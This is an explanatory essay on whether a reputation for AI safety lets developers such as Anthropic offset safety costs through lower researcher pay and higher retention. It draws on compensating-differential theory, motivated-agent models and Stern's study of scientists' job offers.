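# Can a reputation for safety pay for itself through cheaper and more loyal AI researchers?

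## The claim, the cost of safety and how AI researchers are paid

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence give up some money, computing power, time and sales to make it safer. They pay people to look for dangerous abilities in a new model, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and sometimes hold back a product or turn away a customer. Researchers often call what a company gives up the alignment tax, or safety tax. A plainer name is safety cost.

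The cost of safety matters because AI developers compete. If a careful company bears this cost and a careless one does not, the careless one may bring better products to market sooner. One reply is that the careful company recovers some of the money by spending less to hire and keep staff. Researchers who worry about what AI might do would rather work for a developer they trust, so that developer can pay them less than its rivals would, or lose fewer of them. Natixis (2026), an investment manager, stated this claim directly when it described the mission of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as "the reason researchers choose them over bigger paychecks". Natixis was explaining its confidence as an investor, so its remark is better read as a statement of the hypothesis than as evidence for it.

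### Why safety might put a developer behind

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) follows the AI researcher Paul Christiano in defining the safety tax as the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values, compared with an equivalent system that is not. Whoever builds a powerful system first stands to gain a great deal, while the harm from a disaster would fall largely on other people, so each developer has a reason to shift effort from safety to performance. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a simple race model from 2016 in which it can be rational for every entrant to cut its own safety spending to win, even though the risk of a global calamity is then high.

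The strength of this pressure depends on how much developers must give up for safety. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers who face little or no trade-off between safety and performance keep safety high even when they are closely matched. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on a training method, says that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add and takes little away from a model's general abilities. Staff savings available only to careful developers would also encourage safety by lowering its net cost.

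Anthropic seems to feel the pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the prospectus the company published before selling shares to the public. He concluded that Anthropic will not slow its development alone, that it expects to lose to rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI, and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But a prospectus is written for investors, which gives any company a motive to understate what it would sacrifice.

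The four main costs of safety are staff, computing power, delayed releases and refused sales. Spending on staff and computing power appears somewhere in a company's accounts, but losses from delays and refusals mostly do not, so they are easy to overlook and hard to measure.

The staff cost of safety is the pay of researchers, engineers and testers who could otherwise have worked on products or on more capable models. Safety work is hard to separate from product work, since making a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell.

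Safety tests and safety training also run on the same chips as a developer's other work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the alignment tax as a burden of computation and time that slows development. Extra computing power is expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, which the company says costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. A developer in that position either pays the short-term price for the computing power it uses for safety or takes that power from other work.

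Safety training may also weaken a model, and the developer then loses sales or uses more computing power to compensate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats some loss of general performance as inevitable when developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on safety data. It cites an experiment in which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that the one that improved safety more also reduced ability more. *Alignment Pretraining* tested mixing synthetic texts into a model's early training instead and found only a marginal effect on general abilities. There is usually some loss, but its size depends heavily on the method.

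Releasing a model later or to fewer users costs a developer income and gives rivals time to catch up. For example, Anthropic limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyber work, because of safety concerns, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Refused sales are the most visible cost of safety. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has since warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. However, Axios pointed out that Anthropic's Claude app reached first place in the US app store charts after the dispute, and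 that outsiders could not tell whether the company's refusals had lowered its revenue. New customers are a benefit of a reputation for safety, but they should not count as a saving on staff.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that staff savings help to pay for safety is a chain of five claims:

1. Some able researchers value working for a careful developer.
2. The developer can turn this into lower pay or longer service.
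3. It keeps the benefit only while it stays careful.
4. The benefit survives when staff are paid in shares.
5. The benefit is large beside the safety cost.

The easiest part of the claim to accept is that some researchers care about safety. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written by someone who gave up a job at a philanthropic funder, explains the move as possibly the best way to help. Such accounts don't show how many able people feel this way or exactly what they value. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that top researchers also want plenty of computing power, a say in what their employer builds and room to follow their own technical approach. A safety-focused developer, meaning one that recruits on a reputation for safety, deserved or not, may offer all of these, so a researcher who takes less money to join one may be doing so for reasons other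 than safety.

A researcher can care a great deal about an employer's mission and still earn the full market rate. The mission discount is the part of their best outside pay that workers give up to work for an employer whose purpose they share. Anthropic makes a standard offer and does not negotiate, according to Axios, so it has no obvious way to pay its most committed recruits less. Its offer has to attract the marginal hire, the last person it needs to fill its posts, who values the mission least among those it hires. Finding recruits who share the mission also means losing some strong candidates and spending management time on culture. *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate*, by the venture capital firm SignalFire, reports an Anthropic employee as saying that the company is comfortable turning away even top-tier candidates who do not share its values. Anthropic's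 chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview reported by Fortune that he probably spends a third of his time, maybe 40%, on company culture.

The claim also requires the developer to stay careful, since a saving could exist even if it did not. If a developer could drop its safety work and keep its cheap and loyal staff, the profitable course would be to keep the reputation and cut the safety spending. It would then be gaining from good publicity rather than from being careful. People disagree about whether staff can tell a careful developer from one that only has the reputation. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic charges that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that they would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and later released models that did. On this view, prospective staff should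 treat Anthropic as a normal AI company in a race.

Paying researchers in shares ties their wealth to the company's commercial success, so refusing a contract or postponing a release may cost money to people who joined because of the company's caution. Anthropic seems aware of this. One applicant told Axios they were asked in an interview how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero.

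All of this could be true and the saving could still be trivial. The test of size is the offset ratio:

offset ratio = (yearly saving from the mission discount + yearly saving from lower turnover) ÷ yearly safety cost

At a ratio of 1, the reputation pays for the safety work in full. A hypothetical developer that saves $30 million a year on staff and gives up $300 million a year for safety has a ratio of 0.1, so it recovers a tenth of the cost. The saving would still be worth having, but the developer would remain at a disadvantage.

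### The employers

Four companies matter most here. Anthropic, the leading example of a safety-focused developer, is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this legal form requires the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its board.

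Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) judged Anthropic's legal duty to be more significant than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and suggested that the duty might lead some investors to value Anthropic's shares less highly.

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has spent heavily to recruit leading researchers to a new superintelligence group, but several of them left soon afterwards.

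These companies recruit from the same small pool. Axios reported that, within one month, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. So the pay a researcher gives up by working at one of the four is usually an offer from another, and a single high bidder can raise that pay for everyone.

### How AI companies pay researchers

Salary is the simplest part of pay. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, found that Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade.

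Researchers receive equity pay on top of their salary. This consists of company shares, or rights to shares, whose value depends on the later share price. A company may promise to give employees shares, or it may grant options, which let them buy shares later at a price set when the options are granted. Anthropic's Class E stock gives employees a vote on certain limited matters but has no economic value, so it isn't pay. Anthropic also matches donations by its staff, and Rijo reported that this program added $2.0 billion of non-cash charges to the company's third-quarter costs.

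Employees rarely own promised shares at once. The shares vest, meaning that employees come to own them in stages, usually by staying for a set time. If a researcher receives 4,000 shares that vest evenly over four years and leaves after two, she keeps 2,000 and forfeits the rest. Vesting gives employees a reason to stay whether or not they care about the mission. Share grants also make pay hard to compare, because their value can change after a researcher accepts an offer. If the share price rises tenfold after she joins, she may end up far richer than people who took a higher offer that she turned down.

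Employees can't always turn their shares into cash. Google and Meta are publicly traded, so their staff can usually sell vested shares easily. Private companies have no open market for their shares, so staff generally wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy employees' shares at a set price and under rules it writes. 36氪, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported in *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026) that about 600 employees took part in OpenAI's October 2025 sale, which was limited to $30 million per person and to staff who had held their shares for two years. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026.

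The other way for staff to sell their shares is through a stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), after which anybody can buy them. Companies commonly bar staff from selling most of their holdings for some months after a listing. When Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, employees could sell 10% of their shares that day, according to Dina (2026) in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. The value of such pay can also change within hours. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gave an offer price of $83, an opening trade at $111.50 and a price of around $95 by mid-afternoon.

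### Three meanings of "mission-driven"

People who call AI researchers mission-driven may mean that these researchers accept less money, stay longer or work harder. Each would help an employer in a different way, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

A researcher who accepts less money directly lowers the employer's wage bill. Showing that this happened requires knowing what the same person, or an equally able one, could have earned elsewhere at the time. Even a researcher with a high salary may have accepted less, since the rival offer may have been higher.

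When researchers stay longer, their employer spends less on finding and training replacements. Axios also observed that research programs depend on trust and institutional knowledge, and that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. The usual measure of how long people stay is the retention rate, the share of a group of employees still at the company after a stated time. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) reports that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. Devotion to the mission could explain that figure, but unvested shares in a company whose value was rising fast could explain it equally well.

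Researchers who work harder give their employer more or better research for the same pay. Their extra effort does not show up in salary data or retention rates, or in the offset ratio, which counts only pay and turnover. It might be worth more than lower pay or lower turnover, but it is the hardest of the three to observe from outside.

The three also don't always go together. A researcher who took a pay cut for safety may work long hours and still be the first to resign if the company breaks its promises, while a colleague who joined for the shares stays until they vest.

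## How a valued feature of a job can lower its pay

Adam Smith set out the basic argument in 1776, in *Of Wages and Profit in the different Employments of Labour and Stock*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*. If one job in a neighbourhood were clearly better than the rest, he reasoned, people would crowd into it until its advantages fell to the ordinary level, and they would leave a clearly worse job until it improved. Pay is only one of a job's advantages, so an enjoyable job can pay less than others and still fill its posts, while an unpleasant one has to pay more. Smith observed that public hangmen earned more for this reason.

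Economists call the resulting difference in pay, among equally able workers, a compensating wage differential. If a researcher could earn w elsewhere and values some feature of this job at v a year, the lowest pay she will accept here is w − v. For example, if she has an outside offer of $1.0 million and would give up $200,000 a year to work for a careful developer, she will accept $800,000. Heckman (2023) defines a worker's reservation wage as the lowest wage at which she would be willing to stay with her current firm. Her employer can't keep her for less than that, but it may well pay more, so v is the largest mission discount she would accept and the actual discount may be much smaller.

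### Rosen's theory of equalizing differences

The economist Sherwin Rosen turned Smith's argument into a theory of markets in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (1974). He treated each product as a bundle of characteristics. The characteristics aren't priced separately, but buyers can work out the price of each one by comparing what similar products cost. A job is also a bundle. A worker sells her labor and buys the job's features in the same transaction, so her pay is the price of her labor minus the price of those features.

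Rosen later simplified the theory to two kinds of job in *The theory of equalizing differences* (1987), and Williams (2015), in *Equalizing wage differentials*, a set of lecture notes, works through that version. The original example is a workplace with clean or dirty air. The same model applies to careful and careless AI developers if three quantities are relabeled:

- Z is the extra pay a worker would need to take a careless job instead of a careful one. It differs from person to person.
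- Δw is the pay gap, the amount by which careless jobs pay more. It is the same for everyone.
- B is the output per worker that a company gives up by being careful. It differs from company to company.

A worker takes the careless job if Δw is greater than her Z. A company chooses to be careful if Δw is greater than its B, because the lower pay then more than covers the lost output. Pay adjusts until the number of people who want careless jobs equals the number of careless jobs on offer. Write G(Δw) for the share of workers whose Z is below the gap, and F(Δw) for the share of companies whose B is below it. If all companies are the same size, the gap settles where

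G(Δw) = 1 − F(Δw)

Leaving turnover aside, the offset ratio is Δw divided by B, the two amounts each company compares. Every careful company in Rosen's model has a ratio of at least 1, because any company with a lower ratio would have stopped being careful. This result follows from assuming that companies care only about profit, so it lends little support to the claim that safety pays for itself. The careful companies in the model are those that can be careful most cheaply, and the rest have no reason to join them.

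Suppose a developer with 5,000 employees gives up $1 billion a year for safety. That is $200,000 per employee, which is its B. If its staff accept $50,000 less than they could get elsewhere, it recovers a quarter of the cost, and in Rosen's model it would stop being careful. A real company might carry on because its founders care about safety or its charter requires it to, but most of the money for safety would then have to come from somewhere other than savings on wages.

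A pay gap also reveals less about workers than one might expect. Rosen himself warned that price data "generally contain less information than is commonly supposed". The gap equals Z only for a worker who is indifferent between the two jobs. Everyone else at a careful company would have accepted a lower wage. Economists call the difference between their actual pay and the lowest wage they would accept a rent. Williams shows that the average rent grows with the spread of tastes and is zero if everybody has the same taste. So a careful company can have many devoted staff even when the pay gap is small.

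AI research does not fit Rosen's assumptions. Lang and Majumdar describe his result as applying to a market with many firms and many workers, in which prices adjust until supply meets demand everywhere. At the frontier of AI, a handful of companies compete for a small pool of people. In the simple model, all workers are also equally productive, which is not true of AI researchers. Rosen also assumed that everyone perceives the same amount of each characteristic, even if they value it differently. That is reasonable for dust in the air, but well-informed people disagree about how careful Anthropic is.

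Rosen also assumed that buyers cannot separate features that are sold together, but a researcher partly can. If she wants safer AI, and not just a clear conscience, she could take the higher salary at a careless company and donate the difference to people who do safety research. She should then accept lower pay at the careful company only if her own work there does more good than the donation would. This probably limits how much pay the most calculating idealists will give up, especially when the difference would pay for several other researchers.

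Economists have had trouble finding compensating differentials in wage data. Williams recounts a 1977 study by Robert Lucas, which combined survey data on earnings with descriptions of more than 14,000 jobs. Repetitive jobs did pay more, as the theory predicts, but jobs that required physical strength generally paid less. A 1980 review by Charles Brown found some clear support for the theory and "an uncomfortable number of exceptions". The usual explanation is that abler people earn more and spend part of their earning power on better conditions, so the pleasant jobs fill up with well-paid people. Comparing average pay at Anthropic and Meta would run into the same problem. (The economist Scott Stern later separated taste from productivity by comparing several offers to the same scientist.)

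Scarcity also affects pay, so a pay difference may not reflect how pleasant the work is. Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets found that physicians earned about 32% more than dentists. They considered whether longer training, riskier incomes or other features of the work could explain the difference, but concluded that most of it came from the American Medical Association's limits on entry to the profession. Top AI researchers are scarce because few people have the ability and experience, so their pay can change a lot even when the work stays equally pleasant.

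### The marginal hire sets the discount

Suppose five equally able researchers each have an outside offer of $1 million, but they would accept 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 percent less to work for a particular safety-focused developer. The developer pays everyone it hires the same amount, so it must offer enough to attract the least committed of them.

| Researchers hired | Discount the last one accepts | Pay for each | Total saving | Added cost of the last hire |
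|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $600,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| 2 | 30% | $700,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 |
| 3 | 20% | $800,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 4 | 10% | $900,000 | $400,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 5 | 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,400,000 |

The total saving rises to $600,000, stays there for the third hire, and then falls to zero. The last column shows why. The fourth researcher will accept $900,000, but hiring her means raising the other three from $800,000 to $900,000 as well. Hiring her therefore adds $1.2 million to the company's total pay, which is more than the market rate for a researcher with no interest in the mission.

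If the developer could pay each person her own reservation wage, it would save $400,000 on the first, $300,000 on the second, and so on, for a total of $1.0 million. But it would have to know what each person would accept, and a researcher who would give up 40% has an incentive to say she would give up nothing. *Imperfect Competition, Compensating Differentials and Rent Sharing in the U.S. Labor Market* (Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler, 2017) assumes that employers cannot see an individual's tastes. In its model, a firm that wants to grow therefore has to offer higher wages to all workers of a given type.

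Employers may also think it unfair to pay people according to their devotion. Dario Amodei refused to respond individually to Meta's offers, and he defended Anthropic's fixed offers as fair in an interview reported by Fortune (2025). Meta, by contrast, reportedly offered one researcher who had worked at Apple more than $200 million (Entrepreneur, *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*). Amodei argued that someone should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because they were lucky enough to attract Mark Zuckerberg's attention. The same principle rules out paying researchers less because they are devoted.

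This suggests that the discount will shrink as a company grows quickly. A developer with 50 employees can hire only the most committed workers. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put Anthropic's employee costs at $107,000 per worker each month, which implies a staff of about 5,300. Even if the first few dozen people would have worked there for half their market pay, a single pay scale has to be high enough for the least committed of thousands, so those early employees get a raise they did not need.

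Two things could slow the decline. The list may get longer, since more researchers may come to care about safety as AI becomes more powerful. And a company with several pay scales has a marginal hire on each. It might keep a discount among safety researchers, if many people want the few posts available, while paying the full market rate to the engineers who run its data centers. But the company would have to grade the two groups separately, and a safety researcher who could do either job might then ask to move.

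A company that pays everyone the full market rate can still gain from its mission through lower turnover. If all five researchers earn $1.0 million, the most committed one still values her job at $400,000 a year above her pay, so a rival would have to offer more than $1.4 million to hire her away. In this example, her loyalty is greatest in money terms when the company saves nothing on her salary.

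### When several employers want the same people

The five-researcher example has a single safety-focused developer. Suppose instead that there are two, that the researchers like them equally, and that each has two posts to fill. Together they need four people, so the 10% that the fourth researcher would give up limits what both can save. Each saves at most $200,000, whereas one alone would have saved $600,000. If each company has three posts, they need six people, but only four of the five researchers care about the mission, so the companies bid against each other until the discount is gone.

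Whether trusted employers can pay less depends on the number of motivated researchers compared with the number of posts at those employers. When motivated researchers are plentiful, they compete for the posts, and the employers keep much of the surplus through lower pay. Employers have to compete for researchers if there are plenty of posts, so the researchers get the full market rate as well as an employer they approve of.

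The second company also gives researchers a better outside offer. A researcher may be willing to give up $400,000 to avoid working for a careless developer, but she has no reason to give up anything if another careful developer offers her the full $1.0 million. So a reputation for safety lowers pay most when few other employers have one. This makes the saving an awkward way to spread good practice, because it shrinks for everybody if rivals become careful to get it and researchers believe them. But those rivals also take on the cost of safety, so the first company has a smaller disadvantage to make up.

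Competition probably won't remove the whole saving, because researchers do not see the careful employers as interchangeable. One may prefer Anthropic's approach to safety, another may have friends at Google DeepMind, and a third may not want to move to a different city. Lamadon and colleagues used US tax records of firms and workers from 2001 to 2015 to study how much such preferences matter. They measured how much the pay of existing workers changed when their firm did better or worse, and inferred from this how readily workers would move for money. On average, workers would have given up 13% of their wages to stay in their current jobs, and firms and workers split the total surplus about equally.

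The 13% is a benefit that workers keep, because they would have accepted a pay cut of that size but their employers did not impose one. It also covers every reason for preferring a job, including the commute and the hours. For both reasons, it is not a mission discount. The study does offer some support for such a discount. It found that more productive firms tend to have better working conditions, which hold down the wages they have to pay. A rich company can therefore pay very well and still pay less than it would if the job were worse.

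Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found that workers agree on which firms pay the most but disagree on which they would rather work for, which is further evidence that tastes differ. Features other than pay accounted for half of the variation in what the same worker would earn at different firms. Because workers disagree, each employer has some people who prefer it to all the others. A safety-focused developer does best if its admirers think it is the only one worth trusting, and worse if they regard several companies as about equally good.

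### Motivated workers and weaker incentive pay

A mission may affect how hard researchers work as well as what pay they will accept. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) studies organizations such as public bureaucracies and private nonprofits, where staff often believe in the organization's mission. Employers cannot observe effort directly, so they would ordinarily pay a bonus for good results, but someone who already wants the project to succeed needs a smaller bonus.

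In a simple version of the model, a project either succeeds or fails, and the worker's effort e is the probability that it succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer. It is worth θ to the worker, on top of any bonus b, and θ is zero for a worker who cares only about money. Effort costs her e²/2. She works up to the point where a little more effort would cost her as much as it brings in, which gives

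e = b + θ

The employer keeps π − b when the project succeeds, so it chooses the bonus that makes (π − b)(b + θ) as large as possible. The result is

b = (π − θ)/2 and e = (π + θ)/2

The more the worker cares (the higher θ is), the smaller her bonus and the greater her effort. If θ is as large as π, the employer pays no bonus.

For example, suppose success is worth $800,000 to the employer, with all amounts in the model measured in millions of dollars. A worker who cares only about money gets a $400,000 bonus for success and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker who values success at $200,000 gets a $300,000 bonus and succeeds 50% of the time. The employer's expected profit, before any fixed salary, rises from $160,000 to $250,000. Of this $90,000 gain, $80,000 comes from more frequent success and only $10,000 from lower expected bonuses. The offset ratio would therefore exclude most of the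 benefit.

These formulas assume that the worker is indifferent to risk, has no savings from which the employer could collect a penalty, and has no outside offer good enough to force the employer to pay more. Competition would weaken the last assumption, because a second employer with the same mission could offer her a larger bonus and she would keep more of the gain. But she would still need $200,000 less in bonus than a colleague indifferent to the mission to put in the same effort.

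The benefit also depends on the match between worker and mission, because a worker who is devoted to one mission may not care about another. Besley and Ghatak emphasize that good matches make an organization more efficient, but they also warn that matching can entrench conservatism, since people who joined for a mission tend to resist changes to it. This resistance could hinder a hospital that needs to reform, but the founders of a safety-focused developer might want staff who would resist a move away from safety.

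Unlike the organizations in the model, a frontier AI company has both a mission and shareholders. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as an attempt to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Workers in the model know which mission they are signing up for, but a researcher who joins such a company has to guess whether it will put its mission or its shareholders first when the two conflict.

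In the model, the employer and the worker also both want the project to succeed. That fits a researcher who tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It fits less well for a researcher who took the job because she fears powerful AI and whose manager asks her to make the next AI model more powerful. Her θ for that project could be negative. If success would bother her as much as losing $200,000, the same formulas give a bonus of $500,000 and a success rate of 30%. So a mission that makes safety staff cheaper could make some staff more expensive when they work on capabilities, unless they believe that a careful company needs powerful AI models to have any influence.

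AI companies give their researchers a great deal of equity, but this does not contradict the model's prediction of weak incentive pay. Shares give most employees a strong reason to stay but little reason to work harder, because one person among more than 5,000 can do very little to move the share price.

### Low pay as a screen

An employer might also want to pay less because low pay deters some applicants. Brekke and Nyborg (2008), in *Attracting responsible employees*, compared "green" firms, which voluntarily bear the cost of behaving responsibly, with "brown" firms, which don't. Some workers in their model are morally motivated, so they prefer green firms and shirk less when nobody is watching, but firms cannot tell them from other workers. Nyborg (2014), in *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, explained that low pay can separate the two groups because it puts off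 people who care only about their own earnings, while a motivated person may accept it to work for a responsible employer.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could pay for safety. Suppose a motivated worker produces $1.3 million a year and an unmotivated one $1.0 million. Being careful costs a company $400,000 a year per worker, and competition forces every company to pay its workers whatever is left. A careful company with only motivated staff can pay $900,000, while a careless company with only unmotivated staff can pay $1.0 million. If motivated workers would give up as much as $500,000 to work for a careful employer, they choose the careful company. Unmotivated workers choose the higher pay, and both kinds of company survive. The motivated workers' higher output covers $300,000 of the $400,000 safety cost, and their lower pay covers only $100,000.

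Careful companies do better when effort matters more. Say a motivated worker produces $2.0 million instead, and half of all workers are motivated. If everybody works for careful companies, average output is $1.5 million and pay is $1.1 million. A careless company that offered slightly more would lose money, because it would attract only unmotivated workers, who produce $1.0 million each. It would have to pay more than $1.6 million to attract the motivated workers too, which is more than the average worker produces. So no careless company can survive, even though half of all workers don't care about responsibility.

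The most striking result in Brekke and Nyborg's article is that responsible firms can drive every other firm out of business if hidden effort matters enough. This is a stronger claim than that staff savings offset part of the cost of safety. In the second example, however, low pay no longer separates the two types of worker, because the careful companies employ all the workers and pay more than a careless one could. In the working paper version, Brekke and Nyborg (2005) noted that the two types can either separate or mix.

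The model relies heavily on two assumptions about workers. One is that employers cannot observe effort. Managers at an AI company can read a researcher's code and see whether a training method worked, so shirking on product or capabilities research is hard to hide for long. The assumption fits safety testing better. A tester who looks carefully and finds no dangerous ability reports much the same result as one who barely looked, and the company may not learn the difference until something goes wrong.

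The other assumption is that people who care about responsibility also work hard. This is plausible for someone who feels a duty to do both, but a researcher can worry a great deal about AI and be disorganized, and another can work 80 hours a week out of pure ambition. If the two traits are only weakly correlated, a careful company gets staff who agree with it but are not much more productive, and it largely loses the extra output that covered most of the cost in the example.

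Finally, pay screens for motive only if it is low enough to put some people off. Kabir's figure for Anthropic is about $1.3 million per worker a year, which would attract almost any engineer who cares only about money. Pay that high can screen only the few people with much larger offers, such as those Meta tried to recruit. The company has to learn everyone else's motives in some other way, which is one reason to ask about them in interviews.

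## Do scientists accept lower pay for research freedom?

Some of the best evidence that researchers accept lower pay for something else they value comes from biologists. Some companies let their scientists publish results in journals and pursue their own projects, while others keep results secret and assign the work. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, asked whether the more open companies pay less. Publishing differs from safety, but biologists, like AI researchers, vary enormously in ability and hold professional values that a commercial employer may not share.

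### How ability hides the discount

Research freedom, like other pleasant features of a job, tends to go to more capable and better-paid people. Credit for a discovery goes mostly to whoever makes it first, so the scientists most likely to be first value the chance to publish most. Companies also gain more from letting their best scientists publish, because well-known researchers get into the best conferences and hear about new discoveries sooner. Companies that allow publishing therefore tend to employ more capable scientists, who would earn more anywhere.

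Surveys of scientists' salaries can make publishing seem to raise pay even if it lowers it. Suppose an able biologist could earn $90,000 at a company that forbids publishing or $75,000 at one that allows it, while a less able biologist could earn $60,000 or $50,000. Both would have to give up a sixth of their pay to publish. If only the abler one thinks this is worth it, scientists who publish will earn $75,000 and those who can't will earn $60,000, so publishing will seem to raise pay by a quarter.

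This is called ability bias. Economists had tried to remove it by comparing workers with the same education and experience, but that removes little of the bias when everybody has a PhD. They had also followed people who changed jobs, but these people are unusual, since many of them either were in jobs that suited them badly or had just become more valuable to employers.

Stern noticed that scientists finishing their training often receive several job offers before accepting one. The offers go to the same person at about the same time, so her ability can't explain why one pays more than another. The employer also has to honor the offer if she accepts it.

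### The biologists' offers

Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern surveyed biologists with PhDs who were looking for permanent research jobs. He found them through four research institutions, two job fairs and a website where scientists posted their résumés. In total, 107 people told him about 223 offers. He dropped offers for non-research jobs, such as management consulting, and then everyone with only one offer, which left 166 offers to 66 people. Companies made 68 of these offers, and the rest came from medical centers, universities and government laboratories. The average starting salary was about $62,000.

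His basic regression was

ln(salary) = personal constant + θ × (1 if the job allows publishing, 0 if not) + error

The personal constant, or fixed effect, is a separate number for each scientist. It accounts for anything about her that raises or lowers all her offers alike, including her ability. θ therefore measures how much lower the same scientist's offers are from employers that let her publish.

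| Comparison | θ (standard error) | Salary where publishing is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No personal constants | +0.03 (0.18) | 3% higher |
| Personal constants | −0.27 (0.11) | 24% lower |
| Also allowing for promotion prospects, bonus and stock options | −0.24 (0.10) | 21% lower |
| Also allowing for type of employer | −0.18 (0.10) | 16% lower |
| Same, without university and postdoctoral offers | −0.14 (0.08) | 13% lower |

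Publishing appears to make almost no difference to pay unless the analysis includes personal constants, in which case a discount appears that Stern put at about 25%. The last row matters most for AI developers because it excludes universities, which differ from companies in many ways. Its estimate is fairly imprecise, and the true value probably lies within two standard errors of it, between a discount of about 26% and a premium of about 2%.

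The estimate also depends on perhaps ten biologists who had both an offer that allowed publishing and one that didn't. Scientists whose offers all had the same publishing policy can't be used to measure its effect on pay, and about 91% of the offers allowed publishing, so only ten or so did not.

Stern's other measures of freedom varied more and were also linked to lower pay. Just under half of the offers let scientists continue their current projects, and these paid 22% less before he added controls and about 10% less afterwards. Among non-academic offers, going from the weakest to the strongest incentives to publish lowered pay by about 20%. When he asked people to rank their offers, only 16 of 53 gave the best-paid one the top rank for freedom to choose projects. But when he put all the measures into one regression, the effect of permission to publish shrank to −0.06, with a standard error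 of 0.11. So scientists seem to accept lower pay for a package of freedoms, but the data can't show how much pay they give up for each one.

Stern kept his conclusion in the published version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) and again stressed that it depends on the researcher fixed effects. In another set of lecture notes, *Scientific workforce*, Williams (2015) gives the main published estimate as −0.19 and interprets it as a discount of about 20%, though −0.19 on a log scale is about 17%. The published sample had 164 offers, and the pay difference was again less clear among the non-academic ones. I would therefore treat 25% as the high end of Stern's results.

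The method assumes that all of a person's offers are equally serious, and that people with several offers resemble people with one. Stern tested both assumptions in the published version. According to Williams, accepted and rejected offers looked comparable, and so did the two groups of candidates. Employers who forbid publishing may also differ in some other way, which is harder to rule out. If they also expect longer hours, for example, part of the pay difference attributed to publishing is extra pay for those hours.

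### Taste and productivity

Stern explained why the discount could have been zero, or even negative, among scientists who love to publish. Their taste for open science lowers the pay they will accept. But open science can also make them more productive, because people who publish and attend conferences learn about discoveries earlier. If a company can't easily replace them, they can bargain for a share of the extra output. In his model, allowing publishing changes pay by

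a(φp − t)

where a is the scientist's ability, t is the value she places on open science per unit of ability, p is the extra output it brings per unit of ability, and φ is the share of that output she can bargain for.

A scientist with an ability of 1 might value open science at $20,000 a year. If it also raises her output by $30,000 and she captures a third of that, her pay falls by only $10,000, half of what the freedom is worth to her. Her employer gains $40,000, including $30,000 in extra output, before paying for conferences and similar expenses. If she captured two thirds of the extra output, her pay would not fall at all.

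Some evidence supports the productivity effect. *Why do firms publish* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which publishing improved companies' innovation. Stern suspected that lower pay for scientists explained part of such results. He calculated that if scientists' pay makes up two thirds of a company's research budget, paying them 20% less lets the company employ nearly 15% more of them for the same money. That would account for about 40% of the productivity advantage that earlier researchers measured at drug companies with strong incentives to publish.

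This is close to the argument about safety, since a practice that looks like a cost pays for part of itself. But Stern's calculation treats the cost of open science as already spent and leaves it out, whereas the offset ratio divides by the cost of safety. Open science can also cost more than travel and journal fees. Gans, Murray and Stern (2013) point out in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* that disclosure can weaken a company's competitive position.

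Safety may raise or lower productivity. A careful developer might attract excellent colleagues, which would make each researcher more productive and let her bargain for higher pay. But its rules might also slow her down. If she would accept $20,000 less to work there but the rules reduce the value of her output by $30,000, the company is $10,000 worse off even if it pays her the full $20,000 less.

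### Scientists who would give up publishing for nothing

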